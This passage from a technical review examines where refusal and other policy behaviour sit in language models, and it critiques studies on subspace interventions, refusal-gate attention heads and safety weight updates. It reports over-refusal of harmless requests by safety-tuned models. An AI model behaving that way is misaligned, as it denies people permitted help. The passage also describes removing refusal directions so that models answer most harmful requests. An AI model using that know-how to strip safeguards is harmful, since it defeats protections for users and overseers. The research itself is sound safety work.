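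Large models have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that maps a feed-forward layer's 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions leaves at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions with no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an effect in such a layer using sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found that heads in blocks 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward part of block 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden layer of that feed-forward part and another in the residual stream after block 8. They split each direction into a connected part and a disconnected part. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong one, where 100% means a tie on average.

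| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the right name, while swapping a single direction inside it cut that name's lead by almost half. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the names' positions. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for most subspaces in this field, but a DAS result from inside a feed-forward layer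 needs to be retested without the disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Activations vary with the input in directions that later matrices ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a useful direction should have no component along them. They point out that even the third hidden number in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer, has such a component. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that swapping along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

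The connected part in that calculation has a length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along directions of length one. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives 5 after all. However, rescaling the connected part of the illusory direction also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer lets the illusory direction play the role of the correct one. For GPT-2, their argument relies on separate evidence that attention heads carry the signal and the feed-forward part contributes little.

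The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the 46.7% reduction. Because only 4.2% of answers changed, Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the feed-forward layer. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. That is true, but in this task the right name starts with average odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues fairly point out that several components, each with an effect of this size, could change the answer together.

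They also searched for directions that replace one fact with another, using a single pair of facts at a time. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here, because a direction fitted to one pair may only return the source's answer. But better training would not remove the problem in the small network, where the misleading direction works on all inputs. Researchers can also swap the whole component, test the connected part alone and measure how much each part varies on ordinary prompts. If swapping the whole component has no effect but swapping one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction probably shows something the model could do but does not.

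### A learned subspace where average differences failed

Steele and colleagues studied how a model keeps apart what is true and what is pictured, believed or imagined. A typical prompt tells Qwen2.5-3B that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They looked for a subspace that determines which of the two colours the model gives, and tested it at layer 34 of 36 on new prompts:

| Swapped subspace | Model gives the painting's colour |
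|---|---|
| Random, rank 1 | 58.3% |
| Average difference, rank 1 | 58.3% |
| DAS, rank 1 | 88.3% |
| DAS, rank 2 | 96.7% |
| DAS, rank 4 | 100% |

The difference between average activations did no better than a random direction, but DAS reached full control with four directions. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, a single learned direction was enough. A researcher who tried only the average difference would have concluded that the model has no such subspace. Steele and colleagues attribute the random direction's high score to colour information that leaks through any direction when they swap at full strength, and they count only the margin above that score.

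They then trained a rank-8 subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to others, for example from "if things were different" to "Alice believes". On a scale where 0 is the random score and 1 is the score in the original context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon. All three averages exceed 0.7, the threshold set in advance for calling the mechanism shared, but Qwen and Falcon only just pass, and both fell below it in at least one of three runs. A subspace overfitted to its training prompts would not transfer this well. Transfer is weaker evidence against an unused pathway, because such a pathway could also work across contexts.

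Another of their experiments bears directly on rules. The prompt told the model to send blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour that Qwen reported did so every time and never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, but it changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. A model can therefore depend on different directions when it reports a fact and when it acts on it. The separation was less clean in Falcon, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. A test of the dosage subspace should count doses in the model's answers, because asking the model whether it may recommend a dose could lead to a different subspace.

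### One subspace for 34 relations

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country to capital, followed by a new query. They used 34 relations with 90 queries each. To find the subspace, they computed how the activations at layer 30 vary with the target outputs and applied SVD to the result. The top 68 to 73 directions, depending on the run, accounted for 98% of this shared variation. These directions form a single subspace for all the relations.

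They then scrambled the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation, and restored parts of the activation from the intact run. Without restoration, accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 66.0% for the intact prompts.

| Restored part | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
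| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

The remaining dimensions of the activation recovered nothing on their own, but adding them to the learned subspace raised accuracy by another five points, so they matter at least in combination with it.

Tang and colleagues also tried to switch the model from one relation to another. Swapping the learned subspace gave the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without intervention, 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank and 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task. The random control is weak, because 73 random directions contain only about 1.8% of the squared length of any difference. The unrelated task is a better control, and so is the failed intervention on the other 4,023 dimensions.

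It is less clear that the subspace represents relations. The intact run may already have held the answer by layer 30 of 32, and both runs in the restoration test used the same query, so swapping in the subspace's content could simply have inserted "Paris". The subspace's rank also suggests that it may hold answers. If the target outputs had recorded only which of the 34 relations applied, the method could have found at most 34 directions. It found at least 68, so the outputs must have contained finer information, presumably about the answers themselves. Inserting the subspace's content from a query about France into a query about Japan could settle the matter. The answer "Tokyo" would show that the subspace carries the relation, while "Paris" would show that it carries the answer.

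### When an intervention has no effect

If removing the dosage subspace after block 16 changes nothing, the model might not use the subspace, or it might compute the information again. If the intervention affects only the last token, the instruction is still present at earlier tokens, and a head in block 20 can copy it to the last token again. Makelov and colleagues mention the related possibility that backup components, which normally do little, become active when an intervention disturbs the usual route.

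A researcher can test for this by measuring whether the removed component returns in later blocks, or can remove it at every token and every later block. This broader intervention does more damage in general, so the random control must be equally broad.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) ran into this difficulty with financial documents. They inserted a paragraph about a risk, such as a legal settlement, into the filings of 12 companies and asked Qwen3.5-9B-Base whether to buy, hold or sell. In filings of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points on average.

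To build a risk subspace, they picked 24 sparse-autoencoder directions that respond to language about risk and kept the top eight directions from an SVD. These risk directions were easy to read. At the inserted paragraph, they were about sixty times as active as at neutral text in the same place. Liu and Liu then tried three interventions:

- They removed the subspace at the last token before the decision in short documents, or restored its content there in long ones. The effects were at most half a percentage point, no larger than those of random subspaces of the same rank and size, an unrelated concept or another layer.
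- They removed the subspace from every token of the paragraph at layer 16. The effect differed from that of a random removal by −0.0024, with a t-statistic of −1.38.
- They took the difference that the paragraph made to the last token's activation in a short document and added it in a document of 128,000 tokens. The effect was 0.0002 or less, and adding a random direction did slightly more.

Removing the subspace at layer 24, a wrong-layer control, gave a t-statistic of 2.41 in the wrong direction. With 12 companies, that would ordinarily count as significant, which shows how noisy these measurements are. The model's usual number format also rounds scores in steps of about 0.125, which could hide effects of the size the researchers were looking for, so they recomputed the scores more precisely.

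If the layer-16 result of −0.0024 is a change in the probability of "sell", its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.1 percentage points. Removing the subspace at this layer could therefore reduce that probability by at most about a fifth of the paragraph's 3.2-point effect. Liu and Liu add that later layers may have recomputed the removed information.

Their later experiments support the idea that the information takes several routes. Cutting off the attention heads that attended most strongly to the risk paragraph left the decision unchanged, but cutting off all the heads removed 44–48% of the paragraph's effect. The model also has layers that compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. When Liu and Liu replaced this memory with one from a document without the paragraph, about 65% of the effect disappeared. The two figures add up to more than 100% because information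 passes between the routes. An intervention on eight directions at one layer could easily miss an effect spread across several routes.

### Function instead of subject

Liu and Liu also used a probe that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026, which reads an activation along directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. At the inserted paragraph, the probe detected risk-related words about equally well in short and long documents. At the last token before the decision, it detected nothing specific to the paragraph. The probe groups directions by their function of expressing words, not by subject. Words from medicine, law and finance all have such directions, so detecting a medical term with this probe would not be evidence of a separate medicine subspace.

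Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers can use different subspaces to recognise a known task and to learn a new one. They trained the models on artificial data, such as rolls of biased dice. When a sequence came from dice seen in training, the model's activations were mixtures of directions for the known dice. With enough variety in training, the model could also handle unfamiliar dice, for which it used a subspace nearly orthogonal to those directions.

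The subspace that Steele and colleagues found in Qwen also has a function, which is to select the context an answer should come from. A related direction, which distinguished reality from a film, worked for properties as different as hair, wealth and height. A model might similarly have one subspace for whether an instruction is in force and represent its content elsewhere. Removing that subspace would disable the rules on doses, legal advice and brands together, as in Pattern B.

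## Interventions on refusal and other policy behaviour

Researchers have tested refusal by intervention more often than any other policy behaviour. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depended largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Later work found several directions, including cones of directions reported by Wollschläger and colleagues. If refusal has several dimensions, each policy rule might have its own subspace within a larger refusal subspace.

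The evidence for such a division is mixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. But steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A shared component could explain this. For example, two directions have a cosine of 0.5 if half of each one's squared length comes from a shared direction and the other half from parts perpendicular to each other. Consistent with this explanation, a sparse-autoencoder analysis in the same paper found refusal features common to all the categories, plus category-specific features that shape the style of the refusal.

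*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Accounting for 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more directions for over-refusal. This could mean that over-refusal involves more dimensions, but activations also vary with the subject of a request, and the wrongly refused requests may cover more subjects.

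### Estimating a refusal subspace

A linear probe returns one direction, so it cannot find a subspace with several dimensions. The Recursive Feature Machine can. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, applied it to the activations of five Qwen models on 720 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless one of similar structure. The method alternates between fitting a predictor and asking which directions the predictor is sensitive to:

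1. Start with a matrix M that defines a distance between activations u and v:

distance(u, v) = √[(u − v)ᵀM(u − v)]

2. Fit a predictor of whether a request is harmful. For a new activation, it gives weight to each training example according to exp(−distance/L), where L is a constant, so nearby examples count most.
3. At every training example, compute the gradient g, which measures how fast the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes.
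4. Replace M with the average of ggᵀ over the examples, or with a blend of that average and the old M. This stretches the distance along directions that affect the prediction and shrinks it along the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 a few times. The directions along which M is largest (its top eigenvectors) span the estimated subspace.

For example, suppose a request is harmful exactly when the first two numbers in its activation have the same sign, and a third number is irrelevant. In four examples, the first two numbers are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Neither number alone predicts harm, so a linear probe does no better than chance. The product x₁x₂ is a good predictor, and its gradient g is (x₂, x₁, 0). Averaging ggᵀ over the four examples gives a matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the method returns the plane of the first two coordinates. *Toward universal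 steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes this as a supervised form of principal component analysis, which is useful when the label depends on several directions or non-linearly on one direction. The method is not specific to refusal, and *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses it to detect motivated reasoning.

If the starting matrix M has rank one, distances depend on a single direction, every gradient lies along it, and the next M has rank one too. Winninger therefore starts with a mixture of a linear probe's direction and the ten directions along which the activations vary most. The calculation takes seconds on a laptop, while the optimisation that Wollschläger and colleagues use takes hours.

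Winninger then measured how refusal changed as he removed more of the estimated directions. In the smallest models, removing the first direction produced most of the effect. Qwen3-8B answered 20% of harmful requests with one direction removed and 73% with five removed. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, but in Qwen3-1.7B it raised the share of requests answered from 22% to 45%.

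The number of dimensions refusal appears to have depends on the method used to find them, so this result does not establish that refusal in Qwen3-8B has five. Five directions from Wollschläger and colleagues' method raised the share to only 34%. In Qwen3-14B, five directions from the Recursive Feature Machine reached only 19%. Adding the directions to the activations of harmless requests should also make the model refuse, but only the first clearly does so. The second induces some refusals but soon turns the output into nonsense, the third and fourth have little effect, and the fifth has none. Winninger does not know whether this reflects the true shape of the subspace or a mistake in the implementation.

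The labels may contribute to the problem because they record whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. The method could therefore find directions that distinguish kinds of request but have little to do with refusal. Refusals are also hard to score, since some answers accept a request but offer nothing useful. The two language models that Winninger used as judges agreed on 84% of answers.

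### Removing one category's subspace

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether different rules have separate subspaces. They used six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Their five categories were harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious requests, and requests "against policy", which violate a platform's policies. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests for each category.

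The two prompts in each pair contain the same request, but one includes an instruction to comply and the other an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, so the difference between their activations reflects the instruction. Sharma and colleagues subtract the average difference, so the "against policy" subspace consists of the two main directions in which the instruction's effect varies between requests, which is quite different from a representation of a platform's rules.

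Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues remove what they call the decision subspace, because a signal for refusing or complying could make all the categories look alike. They pool the differences from all five categories, apply SVD, and choose the two directions whose values correlate most strongly with the refuse-or-comply score. They project these directions out of the differences, then find a rank-2 subspace for each category in what remains.

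In Llama-3-8B, this step lowered the average overlap between categories from 0.83 to 0.67, but the overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.30 to 0.33 in Mistral-7B. Sharma and colleagues say that the shared decision dominates the raw overlap, but their figures support this only for Llama.

The interventions removed the original category subspaces, which still contained the decision component. The table shows the change in Gemma-2-9B's refuse-or-comply score at the eighth layer from the end. Negative numbers mean less refusal.

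| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual content | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The numbers within each row of the table are nearly the same. If each category had its own subspace, the numbers on the diagonal would be large and the rest small. The choice of subspace to remove accounts for 99% of the variance in the table, and the kind of request tested accounts for almost none. The pattern also holds for the "against policy" subspace, since removing it lowers refusal of copyright requests slightly more than refusal of the requests it came from.

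The same pattern explains why the side effects are lopsided. Removing the "against policy" subspace lowers the score for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful subspace lowers the score for "against policy" requests by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues describe categories like "against policy" as upstream control points, but they removed each subspace at the same layer, so the experiment cannot show that one is upstream of another. A simpler explanation is that some subspaces contain more of whatever determines refusal in general.

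The kind of request matters more in Llama-3-8B, where refusal of copyright requests always changes least. But its subspaces are no more specific, since removing the deceptive subspace has the largest effect on all five categories. In Mistral-7B, removing the sexual-content subspace has the largest effect on all five, lowering every score by more than 16. A drop of 16 multiplies the odds of COMPLY over REFUSE by about nine million. This suggests a severe disturbance, perhaps because the activation's usual component in that subspace is far from zero.

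### Why overlap predicts side effects badly

In Gemma, the subspaces for deceptive requests and sexual content overlap the most, at 0.69, but only removing the deceptive one has a large effect on the other category. The harmful and deceptive subspaces overlap by only 0.09, yet removing the deceptive one lowers refusal of harmful requests by 6.99. Across the last 12 layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so overlap accounts for at most 18% of the variance. The Llama correlation falls to 0.02 if one first removes four decision directions instead of two.

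The overlap between two categories' directions does not determine how removing each one affects refusal. Suppose the model's refusal score is the first coordinate of the residual stream, and the activation is (5, 5). Category A has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and category B has the direction (0, 1), so their overlap is 0.6² = 0.36 in either order. The activation's component along A's direction is 7, so removing it leaves (−0.6, 0.8) and lowers the score from 5 to −0.6. Removing the component along B's direction leaves (5, 0), so the score stays at 5.

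The difference arises because A is 37 degrees from the direction that determines the score, while B is 90 degrees from it. Sharma and colleagues call this closeness to the decision, and they conclude that side effects are strong mainly when two subspaces overlap and the removed one is also close to the decision subspace. Closeness can explain asymmetry because it is a property of each subspace separately.

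However, the angle predicts little of the change in score in the paper's own tables. The angle below is the smaller of the two angles between a category's subspace and the decision subspace, and the change in score is the average over all five kinds of request.

| Subspace removed | Gemma: angle | Gemma: change | Mistral: angle | Mistral: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 57° | −0.3 | 73° | −0.2 |
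| Copyright | 37° | +3.3 | 72° | −1.5 |
| Deceptive | 75° | −7.5 | 35° | −0.5 |
| Sexual content | 80° | +0.9 | 56° | −16.9 |
| Against policy | 49° | −7.8 | 65° | −15.4 |

In Mistral, the subspace closest to the decision has one of the smallest effects. In Gemma, the deceptive subspace has one of the largest effects, although it is 75 degrees from the decision. All five angles in Llama-3-8B are 10 degrees or less, so they can hardly explain differences between categories. For the three larger models, Sharma and colleagues report that larger angles went with stronger side effects in several cases, and they attribute the effects to misalignment with the decision, which contradicts their main conclusion.

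The effect depends on at least two things besides the angle. One is how far the activation extends along the removed directions. In the example, doubling the activation would double the change in the score without changing any angle. Another is the later blocks, which can turn a component perpendicular to the decision into one along it, since orthogonal directions need not be independent.

Removing only the part of a category's subspace that it does not share with others can still affect other categories. Sharma and colleagues tested this in Gemma with the deceptive and sexual-content subspaces. Removing the unshared part of the deceptive subspace changed the score for sexual content by 1.14 and the score for another category by 1.19. Weaker removal reduced both the intended effect and the side effects.

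They also applied the method to sycophancy, with geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion as the categories. This comes close to testing whether one policy behaviour has a separate subspace for each domain, and apparently it does not, at least in this test. In Gemma, removing the opinion subspace lowered the model's tendency to agree with the user by 7.1 to 8.3 on every subject. The overlap between mathematics and science was 0.56 to 0.84 across three models, while opinions overlapped less with the factual subjects.

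All these scores compare the words for two fixed answers, after a prompt that asks the model to choose between them. Measuring only this choice may make the categories look more alike than they would in free text, where a model could refuse, answer partly or change the subject. A rank-2 subspace built from contrasts unrelated to refusal would be a stricter control than random subspaces.

### A gate and its amplifiers

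Subspaces in the residual stream show what the blocks pass on, but not which parts of the blocks turn recognition of a subject into a refusal. Frank found that models can recognise a sensitive subject equally well but respond to it differently, and looked for the parts responsible among the attention heads. The main experiment tested Qwen3-8B on 120 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, one question is about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the other is about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

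Frank's working hypothesis involves two kinds of head. A gate responds to the sensitive subject and starts the process, and later amplifiers strengthen the refusal signal. To find a gate, Frank first ranked the model's 1,152 heads by how much each writes directly towards refusal words. Frank then tested how much the answer depended on a sensitivity direction inside each head. For each of the ten heads that ranked highest in this second test, Frank swapped the head's activation between the two questions in a pair.

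The swap test uses the model's own answer to the control question. Let the cost be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, and let the gap be its cost after the sensitive question minus its cost after the control question. Then

necessity = fall in cost after the sensitive question when the head's activation comes from the control / gap

sufficiency = rise in cost after the control question when the head's activation comes from the sensitive question / gap

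For example, if the loss is 3 after the sensitive question and 1 after the control, the gap is 2. A swap that lowers the loss after the sensitive question to 2.9 gives a necessity of 5%.

The best candidate in Qwen3-8B, a head in block 17, had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results for each pair 10,000 times, and the combined statistic never reached the observed value. The head ranked only 292nd by direct contribution to refusal words, so a search based on that measure would have missed it.

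Later heads depend partly on this candidate gate. When Frank switched it off, the direct contribution to refusal fell in five of six later heads and rose in the sixth. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, switching it off reduced the later contributions by 10.5% on average. Switching off random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9%, and the most influential of ten random heads reduced them by 7.7%. Three of five later heads weakened in Phi-4-mini, and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

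It is less clear that the gate concerns refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall would be improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square even in a model that never refused. Much of the gap must therefore come from the difference in subject. A head that only carries "Tiananmen" forward would pass the swap test, and Frank reports that the candidate head attends mostly to the sensitive word. Qwen3-8B also refused only nine of the 120 sensitive questions, including all eight about Tiananmen. Pairs of questions about the same event, one that the model refuses and one that it answers, would better separate the effect of refusal from that of subject.

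The effect on written answers varies a great deal. In Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 33 answers in each condition:

| Heads affected | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Candidate gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's block | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later block | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several blocks | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several blocks | 14 of 33 |

Intervening on a single head or block made no clear difference, but intervening on heads spread across blocks did. In Gemma-2-2B, however, even intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automated count. The partial dependence between heads in Gemma thus had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. The remaining refusals may come from other heads or from the feed-forward layers. In Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward layers supply about 23% of the direct contribution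 to refusal on varied questions and about 61% on questions about a single topic.

Frank also added the sensitivity direction to the activations of harmless control questions in Qwen3-8B. At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the controls for Xinjiang and half of those for internet censorship, but none of those for Hong Kong or Falun Gong. The percentages are rough because each topic had only eight questions and the labels were automated, but they suggest that the rest of the network responds to the same signal differently depending on the topic.

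The current version of the paper claims less than the conference abstract by Frank, which calls the gate "causally necessary" and reports the same arrangement in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The current version presents the gate as the strongest of ten candidates and says that the tests in nine of the twelve models only identify candidate heads for further study. This caution is justified because the best candidate in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-72B is in the last block, so it has no later heads to trigger.

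### Which blocks carry the behaviour

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) examined where in a model preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers people prefer, takes effect. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of answers, each with one answer preferred and one rejected by human raters. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model raised this score, most of all in a few middle layers. A low-rank approximation of the activations had nearly the full effect.

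The study's author acknowledges that one small model and part of one dataset are a narrow basis. The method also has limits. Because the stream is a running sum, copying the activation after a middle block carries over the combined effect of the whole lower half of the tuned model, so a strong effect at block 8 does not mean that tuning changed block 8 in particular. The low rank is also less surprising if each pair of answers supplies one difference between the models, because 80 pairs can then span at most 80 of the stream's 2,048 dimensions.

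Frank's results show that the apparent location of refusal depends heavily on how it is measured. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive subjects forms in blocks 15 and 16, the candidate gate is in block 17, the amplifiers are in blocks 22 and 23, and the head that writes most strongly towards refusal is in block 35. A probe, a swap and a ranking of direct contributions would each identify a different part of the network. In Phi-4-mini, switching off the heads in any single block left nearly all refusals in place, so refusal seems to be a process that runs through many blocks rather than something contained in one.

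Sharma and colleagues' results at six depths give no sign that a rule has its own subspace before its signal merges into a common decision. In their three smaller models, from the twentieth layer before the end to the last, removing a category's subspace affected that category on average between 0.9 and 1.2 times as much as it affected the others. A rule could still have its own subspace in earlier layers, but a subspace found there could easily represent the subject of the request instead of the rule about it.

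Refusal may also be a poor guide to other policies. Refusals look much the same whatever the request, so a model can produce them efficiently through one decision shared across requests. A limit on discounts or a requirement to cite sources changes the content of an answer and need not involve a choice between refusing and complying. Frank lists privacy protection and restrictions on tool use among the behaviours that models might organise differently.

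## Comparing weight updates

Safety training changes a model's weights, so researchers can also look for a policy subspace in the difference between the weights before and after training. This method needs no contrasting prompts, but it returns everything the training changed, whether or not it relates to the policy.

Two studies from 2025 compared weight updates and reached conclusions that conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can add refusal without damaging what a model already does. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, they concluded that refusal training with LoRA puts safety in a low-rank subspace nearly orthogonal to the rest of the model. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether developers can filter harm out of later training, and found no linear subspace exclusive to safety.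 Adding refusal without damage could be possible even if filtering out harm is not.

### From two sets of weights to a subspace

SVD writes the update ΔW of a single weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, training therefore changes the matrix's output by

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

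Suppose training turns a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (2, 3) and (0, 5). The update has rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Its singular value decomposition has one nonzero term, with σ = 5, v = (0, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The update doesn't change the output for the input (1, 0), but it adds (3, 4) to the output for (0, 1).

Mou and colleagues compare the input directions of the largest pieces, while Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas use the output directions, so the two papers' numbers describe different spaces even for the same matrix.

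Several methods in 2024 were based on the idea that safety has its own place in the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues (2024) found sparse sets of weights whose removal weakened a model's safety, but that freezing those weights did not stop later fine-tuning from undoing the safety training. Safe LoRA, by Hsu and colleagues (2024), computes the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base version, and projects a later LoRA update onto that difference if the two are too dissimilar. *LoX* (2025) explicitly defines the safety subspace as the top output directions of the alignment update. *LSSF* (2026) describes safety directions as distinct from those of general capability.

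### Refusal training with a low-rank update

Mou and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. They compared rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They also tried full fine-tuning with 12,000 general-purpose examples mixed in.

| Model | Refusal training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
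|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |

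LoRA stopped most of the jailbreaks with little drop in scores on MMLU's exam questions or MATH-500's competition problems. The drop was larger in Mistral 7B, whose MMLU score fell from 56.81 to 53.36.

Lost knowledge probably explains little of the collapse in Llama's MMLU score after full fine-tuning. The score fell to 9.34, well below the 25 expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, and they noticed that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. They also trained Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Full fine-tuning with DPO on safety data lowered MMLU to 11.83 but left MATH-500 unchanged at 45.8. So LoRA's benefit came partly from preserving the model's tendency to answer in the expected format. LoRA may have done more to keep refusal from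 spreading to harmless questions than to protect knowledge.

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by orthogonality. For each matrix, they take the top eight input directions of the update, V_Δ, and of the original weights, V₀, and calculate

similarity = largest entry of V_ΔᵀV₀

The paper reports the five matrices with the highest similarity in each model. Their similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the LoRA update avoids interfering with the model's existing abilities because it works in a nearly orthogonal subspace.

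### What a random subspace would score

Mou and colleagues do not report a random baseline, so the following estimate is not from their paper. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Comparing two sets of eight directions gives 64 inner products, the largest of which will typically be about 0.04. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 200 matrices that take 4,096 inputs, and reporting only the five highest values raises the chance level to about 0.06. A similarity below 0.1 is therefore not far from what would be expected for eight random directions.

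A LoRA update may look random on the input side because of how it is initialized. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which the update is a multiple of BA, where A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. Every input direction of BA is a combination of the rows of A. A doesn't change at the first training step, because its gradient is proportional to B, which is still zero. If A stays close to its starting point, the random initialization determines most of the "safety subspace", and training on recipes would produce a similarly low score.

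Unlike LoRA, full fine-tuning has no random starting matrix. At each token, the gradient for a weight matrix is an error vector times the matrix's input, so the update is built from those inputs. Earlier training built the original weights from similar inputs. A similarity above 0.4 is therefore unsurprising, and the contrast with LoRA may reflect the two training methods rather than anything about safety.

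The largest entry is also an awkward measure of overlap because it depends on which directions represent each subspace. Two identical subspaces of rank 8 can have a largest entry of only 1/√8, or about 0.35, if one set of directions is a suitable rotation of the other. A low value does limit the overlap, since 64 entries of at most 0.1 give an overlap of at most 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08. But that limit is about 40 times the chance level of 0.002, so two subspaces with a largest entry of 0.1 could still overlap far more than expected by chance.

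The similarity measure is also a poor guide to interference because directions that contribute nothing to the update can raise it. In a check by Mou and colleagues, the similarity rose substantially when they kept more directions than the rank of the LoRA update, although the extra directions had singular values close to zero.

### Orthogonal to eight directions

Even a similarity of zero would not mean that the update leaves general capability unchanged. Mou and colleagues' derivation requires the original matrix to produce almost zero output for inputs along the update's directions, but those directions can be perpendicular to the matrix's top eight input directions without meeting this requirement.

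If a matrix multiplies three input numbers by 5, 4 and 3, its top two directions correspond to the first two numbers. An update that depends only on the third number is perpendicular to both, but it could subtract three times that number and erase it from the output. A real matrix may use thousands of directions. If its input has 4,096 dimensions and it uses all of them, no update can be perpendicular to every direction it uses. A unit vector spread evenly over those 4,096 directions lies entirely within the space they span, but its inner product with each one is only 0.016.

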